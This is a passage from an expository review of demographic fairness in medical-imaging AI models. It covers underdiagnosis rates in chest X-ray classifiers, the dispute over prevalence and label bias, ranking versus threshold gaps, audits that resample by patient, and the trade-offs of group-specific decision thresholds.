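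This fairness often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the networks on five outside datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate on the original data were also more accurate on the outside data, but fairness was much less predictable. For five of the 16 combinations of finding and attribute, the fairness gap on the original data correlated negatively with the gap on the outside data, so the networks that looked fairest on the original data tended to be less fair at new sites. Three more combinations had only a weak positive correlation.

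Using a model at a new hospital can increase its errors more for one group than for another. On CheXpert, a network trained on that dataset to recognise "no finding" wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, this rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men. A change in disease rates cannot directly cause this gap, because the error rate is calculated only among ill patients. The ill patients, their images or their labels may differ between the hospitals. The researchers also chose a new decision threshold for each dataset, which may have contributed to the gap.

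Removal did help at new sites. Choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps there than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original site. DANN also had the smallest average gap of the six training methods, though Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes the advantage over methods such as GroupDRO as slight. The reported p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, greatly overstate the certainty. Each method has only 42 values, one for each combination of dataset, finding and attribute. A rank test on 42 values per method cannot produce p-values that small, so the test must have treated the 1,000 bootstrap resamples as separate observations.

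Other work supports weakening the encoding of demographic information. Wang and colleagues, who linked augmentation to weaker detection of race, report that it also made networks fairer. In *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Sun, Li and Sun (2026) trained an encoder to reduce the correlation between disease and demographic features, and report greater fairness across eight groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity in CheXpert. Neither result requires complete invariance, so both are compatible with Parikh and colleagues' view that the problem is excess encoding.

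*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* helps reconcile the two sides. It proves that removing demographic information has fundamental limits when the test patients come from the same population as the training patients. Any link between group and disease still holds in that case, so a network that ignores it loses useful information. The link may not hold at another hospital. If older patients had more effusions in the training data only because of how one hospital admitted them, a network that ignores age should do better elsewhere. But men's hearts will still be larger than women's at the new hospital, and a network that cannot allow for this will make the same mistakes.

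## Error rates of patient groups at a shared decision threshold

A diagnostic network gives each image a score. To turn scores into yes or no answers, a hospital chooses a decision threshold and counts images that score at or above it as positive. The hospital usually uses one threshold for all patients. The network can then miss disease more often in one group than in another, even if it ranks ill patients above healthy ones equally well in both.

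### Ill patients called healthy

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and all three combined, a total of 707,626 images. Using the label "no finding", they defined

underdiagnosis rate of a group = P(called "no finding" | in the group and has a finding).

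They used a single threshold for everyone, chosen to give the best overall balance between finding the healthy patients and being right about them.

In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still in patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. Women and young patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and in the combined data, but in the NIH collection the rates were highest in men and in patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that few patients in that collection were over 80, and that the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses it is studying.

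The groups with more missed illness had fewer false alarms. The researchers argue that this rules out simple noise, which would increase both kinds of error. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports the same pattern for a foundation model tested on MIMIC-CXR. In that test, the underdiagnosis rates of women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by around 20 percentage points.

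### The dispute over prevalence and labels

Two responses in *Nature Medicine* questioned what the gaps mean. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) argue, as their title states, that *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, report that the "no finding" label in CheXpert applies to 7% of White, 9% of Asian and 9% of Black women over 40, and to 15%, 14% and 21% respectively of women under 40. They argue that a single threshold should be expected to give unequal error rates when age and disease differ this much between groups.

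Their other objection concerns the labels. Suppose doctors overlook disease in some women and record "no finding". A fair network that detects the disease is then scored as wrong, and a network that has learned to repeat the doctors' mistake is scored as right. A random split puts the same mislabelling into the training and test data, so an unfair network can look fair and a fair one can look unfair. To interpret the measured gaps as underdiagnosis, one must assume that the test labels are mostly right in every group. The training labels come from the same source, so they would be mostly right too, and the network would have had no biased labels to learn from. Bernhardt and colleagues do not claim that the networks are fair.

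The argument about labels doesn't explain the pattern in these data, although it is sound in general. A fair network that detected disease the doctors had missed would appear to raise too many false alarms in women, but these networks raised fewer.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply to both critiques, and their original paper had already addressed prevalence. Their measure does not directly depend on prevalence, and they argue that a group is still worse off if a network misses an illness more often in that group because the illness is rarer there. They also accepted that the labels might contain doctors' biases, and warned that networks could amplify them. The two sides are partly answering different questions, because a patient sent home with an undetected illness is harmed whatever caused the error, but the remedy depends on the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues note that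 resampling or new thresholds can correct for differences in age and prevalence, while systematic mislabelling may require doctors to relabel the images.

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, a later paper that shares two authors with the original study, provides some evidence on the labels. Its rereading of radiology reports found no significant difference in label accuracy between racial groups or between the sexes. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those under 40, so errors in reading the reports probably do not explain the high underdiagnosis rate in young patients. However, rereading the reports could not reveal disease that the original radiologist had missed.

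### Ranking gaps and threshold gaps

Error rates can differ between groups because the network ranks one group's patients less accurately, or because one group's scores are generally higher relative to the threshold. In this invented example, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0.66.

| Group | Average score without the finding | Average score with it | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | AUROC |
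|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| All scores 0.4 lower | −0.4 | 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Only ill patients' scores 0.4 lower | 0 | 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

Sensitivity, the share of patients with the finding whom the network detects, falls to 0.67 in both of the lower rows, but for different reasons. When all of a group's scores are 0.4 lower, its patients keep the same ranking, so its AUROC doesn't change. The network misses more disease and raises fewer false alarms. Lowering this group's threshold to 0.26 restores its sensitivity and false-positive rate exactly. When only the ill patients' scores are lower, the network separates ill from healthy less well. A threshold of 0.26 would still bring sensitivity back to 0.80, but the false-positive rate would rise to 0.40, so restoring both rates would require a better model.

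Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found more missed illness together with fewer false alarms, which is the pattern a shift in scores produces. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* supports this reading for race. On MIMIC-CXR, its networks classified ill Black patients as healthy more often than ill White patients, but the two groups' AUROCs did not differ significantly.

A difference in prevalence can cause such a shift without any fault in the network. Suppose a network outputs accurate probabilities and can estimate a patient's age from the image. Let x be the evidence in the image, on the scale of the reference group above, and π the share of the patient's group to which the label applies. The probability p then satisfies

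log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.5x − 1.125 + log(π / (1 − π)).

For the "no finding" label in CheXpert, π is 9% for Black women over 40 and 21% for those under 40. The difference adds 0.99 to the last term for the younger women, equivalent to raising x by 0.66. A threshold at which the network calls a quarter of the ill older women healthy (a false-positive rate of 0.25) would therefore make it call half of the ill younger women healthy, even though its probabilities were correct for both groups. This supports Bernhardt and colleagues' claim about single thresholds, but only for networks that can recognise the group or something related to it, such as age. Otherwise the network has no basis for scoring two patients with the same x differently.

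### Testing for gaps in 133 models

Lotfinia and colleagues tested which kind of gap is more common, using 702,206 images from ten public datasets. Each of their 133 models combines one of 13 frozen public encoders with a logistic regression that detects one condition. The conditions are 13 findings on chest X-rays (117 models), malignant skin lesions (eight models) and glaucoma in images of the retina (eight models). Each model uses a single threshold, set so that it detects 80% of the positive images in a validation set. A false positive from these models is a false alarm for a disease, unlike a false positive for "no finding", which is a missed illness.

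For each model they computed the AUROC, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate in every group. If m_j is the value in group j, the gap is

Δ = max m_j − min m_j.

This is almost always above zero, even when a model works equally well for everyone, because each value comes from a limited number of patients. To find out how large a gap chance alone would produce, the researchers drew patients at random with replacement 1,000 times, always taking all of a patient's images together. With m*_jb for the value of group j in resample b, they calculated

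Δ_b = max (m*_jb − m_j) − min (m*_jb − m_j).

Subtracting each group's original value removes any real difference between the groups and leaves only the sampling variation. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of resamples with Δ_b ≥ Δ) / (1 + number of resamples).

They then corrected the p-values for the number of models tested.

### One hospital at a time

With patients from all hospitals pooled, 40 of the 117 chest X-ray models had a significant racial gap in AUROC. But only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert recorded race, and their patients differ. All 552 Hispanic test patients came from MIMIC-CXR in Boston, and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian test patients came from CheXpert at Stanford. One model for collapsed lung raised false alarms on 34% of X-rays from Asian patients and 11% of those from Hispanic patients. Differences between the two hospitals could explain much of that gap. Disease rates alone can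 vary widely between collections, and *Apples-to-Apples* reports pleural effusion in 40% of CheXpert images and 12% of NIH images.

Lotfinia and colleagues therefore repeated the tests within each hospital. They also divided each hospital's patients by X-ray view, by age band and by both, and averaged the gap over the strata. The table shows how many of the 117 models had a significant racial gap.

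| Comparison | Gap in AUROC | Gap in false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals pooled | 40 | 117 |
| Within MIMIC-CXR | 0 | 107 |
| Within CheXpert | 0 | 54 |
| Average over hospitals | 0 | 114 |
| Average over hospitals and views | 0 | 102 |
| Average over hospitals and age bands | 0 | 103 |
| Average over hospitals, views and age bands | 0 | 88 |

The median gap in false alarms between patient groups was 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding in MIMIC-CXR, compared with about 4 expected by chance alone. In CheXpert it was 6 per 100, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Differences in view and age explain at most some of these gaps.

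Groups with fewer false positives tended to have more missed disease. In MIMIC-CXR, the racial group with the lowest false-positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 models, about twice as many as expected if the two were unrelated. The tendency was weaker in CheXpert, where this happened in 48 models against an expected 39. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median model had a false-positive rate of 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients, with sensitivities of 50% and 70%. If scores are normally distributed, these rates imply AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.78, with Hispanic patients' scores about half a standard deviation lower. The calculation is rough because it uses medians over many models, but the result fits a shift in scores very well.

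The evidence is weaker for missed disease than for false alarms. No racial gap in sensitivity was significant within either hospital, partly because sensitivity depends only on the images that show the finding, which are much fewer. The original underdiagnosis study had more such images because it counted patients with any disease. Lotfinia and colleagues estimate that chance would produce a gap of 0.017 between that study's race and sex groups. The actual gap was 0.122, which would easily remain significant even if repeated images doubled the gap expected by chance.

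Gaps between women and men followed a similar pattern. In PadChest, a Spanish collection, 8 of 54 models had a significant sex gap in AUROC. Seven of those eight detected an enlarged heart and did better on women. The false-positive rate differed significantly between the sexes in most models on MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, in about half of those on CheXpert, and in none of the 54 on the NIH collection.

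### Insurance, age and the choice of encoder

Insurance groups differ greatly in age. Patients aged 60 or over supplied 81% of the images from people with Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older Americans, compared with 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance. Within hospitals, 59 of the 117 models had a significant insurance gap in AUROC and 116 had one in false positives. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared only patients in the same age band, these numbers fell to 0 and 18. Smaller groups also make real gaps harder to detect, but the median false-positive gap fell from 0.089 to 0.063 even though the gap expected by chance rose from 0.020 to 0.054. Age therefore probably explains most of the gap beyond chance.

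Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly between age bands in 64 models, and the false-positive rate differed significantly in 116. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so changing the threshold cannot remove every difference between young and old patients.

The encoder made little difference to the racial gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues built another 299 models, using 22 encoders that they had trained further on chest X-rays and one with random weights. None had a significant racial gap in AUROC within either hospital. The median false-positive gap was 0.092 for the public encoders, 0.096 for encoders trained on equal numbers of images from each racial category, and 0.093 for the encoder with random weights. The gap can therefore arise without encoder training. The models may still use race, because even an encoder with random weights retains some information about it, as Glocker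 and colleagues found, and every model here had a final layer trained on real diagnoses.

### Counting images instead of patients

Lotfinia and colleagues also measured the effect of resampling patients instead of images. They shuffled the race labels among the patients 100 times, so that any remaining racial gap was due to chance. A sound test should then give a p-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time.

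| Measure | Resampling patients | Treating every image as independent |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 6% | 13% |
| Sensitivity | 7% | 21% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 52% |

Treating each image as an independent sample made about half of the false-positive rate gaps that arose only by chance look significant. The MIMIC-CXR test set has about four images per patient, and a model that raises a false alarm on one of a patient's images will often do so on the others. For real comparisons, chance gaps in the false-positive rate were typically 2.1 times as large as image counts implied, compared with 1.2 times for AUROC. An audit that counts images can therefore exaggerate the contrast between gaps at a threshold and gaps in AUROC.

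### How small a gap the test could miss

The absence of significant AUROC gaps does not prove that the models rank all racial groups equally well. In MIMIC-CXR, the median gap was 0.060, but a gap needed to be about 0.082 to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests. In CheXpert, the median gap was 0.034, and a gap needed to be about 0.065. With hospital, view and age held fixed, a gap needed to reach 0.143, nearly twice the AUROC loss in the last row of the invented example. In that analysis, typically only 258 of the 1,000 resamples were usable, because the others left some group without any positive or any negative images.

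The researchers also tested their method on artificial gaps. They shuffled race again and added random noise to the scores of the smallest group. When the noise created an AUROC gap of about 0.04, the p-value was below 0.05 only 25% of the time. This rose to 64% when the gap was about 0.08. Using many models does not make up for this low power, because they were all tested on the same patients.

But low power does not explain the whole contrast. In MIMIC-CXR, the median false-positive gap was 0.080 larger than chance would produce, while the median AUROC gap was only 0.014 larger. In CheXpert, the AUROC gap was almost exactly what chance would produce. The data are consistent with small racial differences in ranking and clear differences at the threshold. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest testing for equality directly, by setting in advance the largest gap that would count as negligible and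 using enough patients to rule out a larger one.

Skin and retinal images provide less information. None of the AUROC gaps was significant, but gaps by skin type and race typically had to reach 0.07 to 0.08 to be significant. Age gaps in the false-positive rate, however, were large and significant in all 16 models.

### Age gaps in scans for lung clots

*A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models* (2026) also found its largest gaps between age groups. It tested three frozen foundation models, MedImageInsight, MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP, on CT scans from *INSPECT* (Huang, Huo and colleagues, 2023). This dataset contains 23,248 scans from 19,402 Stanford patients at risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The models missed 63% to 80% of the clots in patients aged 18 to 40 and 31% to 41% of those in patients aged 75 to 90. Gaps by race and sex were smaller.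 The age gap also appeared in seven tasks that involved predicting later outcomes, such as death or readmission to hospital.

At least part of this gap comes from how poorly the models rank younger patients' scans. MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP had an AUROC of 0.508 for these patients, barely better than guessing. Changing the threshold can't help at that level, because a threshold that detects 80% of the clots will also flag roughly 80% of the patients without one. The estimate is uncertain, though. The test set has 389 patients aged 18 to 39, and if clots were as common among them as in the whole test set (18% of scans), only about 80 of their scans would show one, and the AUROC would have a margin of error of about 0.07 either way.

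The audit also tried adversarial training to remove information about age. For MedImageInsight, this reduced the gap in missed clots from 0.333 to 0.069 and lowered the overall AUROC by only 0.011. *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities*, a companion study, found the method unreliable for BiomedCLIP. A smaller gap in missed clots can mean that the model ranks young patients better or that it classifies more of them as positive. Comparing young patients' AUROC and false-positive rate before and after training would distinguish between these explanations.

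### Thresholds set by group

If a group's scores differ from other groups' only by a shift, giving that group its own threshold removes the gap in error rates without retraining the model. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers examine the thresholds before trying to improve the encoder, but did not test any method of adjusting thresholds.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list several practical problems with using a separate threshold for each group. A hospital would need to know each patient's group, and how people describe their own race can vary with age and circumstances. Four racial groups, two sexes and four age bands would require 32 thresholds, many of them based on very few patients. With 20 ill patients in a group, a threshold meant to detect 80% of cases might detect between about 60% and 95%. If the model ranks patients less accurately in one group, thresholds alone generally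 cannot equalise both false positive and false negative rates. The hospital would also have to make the model worse for the other group, for example by randomising some of its results. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, training methods that aimed for equal error rates had a similar drawback, because they achieved equality by reducing performance in every group.

Equalising error rates is also open to an objection in principle, even with unlimited data. Suppose 10% of one group and 20% of another have a disease, and x is distributed among the diseased and healthy patients of both groups as in the reference group of the invented example. Equal error rates then require the same cut-off of 0.66 on x in both groups. By the formula for p, that cut-off corresponds to a 9% risk of disease in the first group and an 18% risk in the second. A patient from the first group with a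 10% risk would therefore get further tests, while a patient from the second with a 15% risk would not. For this reason, *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* favours estimating risk as accurately as possible and applying one risk threshold to everyone.

The choice between shared and separate thresholds depends partly on calibration, meaning whether patients with the same score are equally likely to be ill whatever their group. If calibration differs between groups, a shared threshold treats patients with equal risk differently, and separate thresholds can correct this. When scores are equally calibrated, separate thresholds equalise error rates but treat patients with equal risk differently. In the same study's networks for "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR, calibration error did not differ significantly between Black and White patients, which counts against using separate thresholds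 for them. But that check relied on labels taken from radiology reports. The study also compared scores with deaths in hospital, and found that patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other" died more often than other patients with the same score. Deaths do not depend on a radiologist's opinion, though they are affected by the care patients receive.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues still consider equal underdiagnosis rates desirable, because a missed illness delays treatment. But equalizing the rates can widen the gap between groups in how reliable a "no finding" result is. In the researchers' data, this result was already more reliable for younger patients, because fewer of them were ill. A stricter threshold for calling young patients healthy would make it more reliable still, and would send more healthy young people for unnecessary tests.

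A hospital can avoid some of these problems if it knows why the scores shift. William Lotter set a separate threshold for each X-ray view, which reduced the racial gap in underdiagnosis without needing to know a patient's race.
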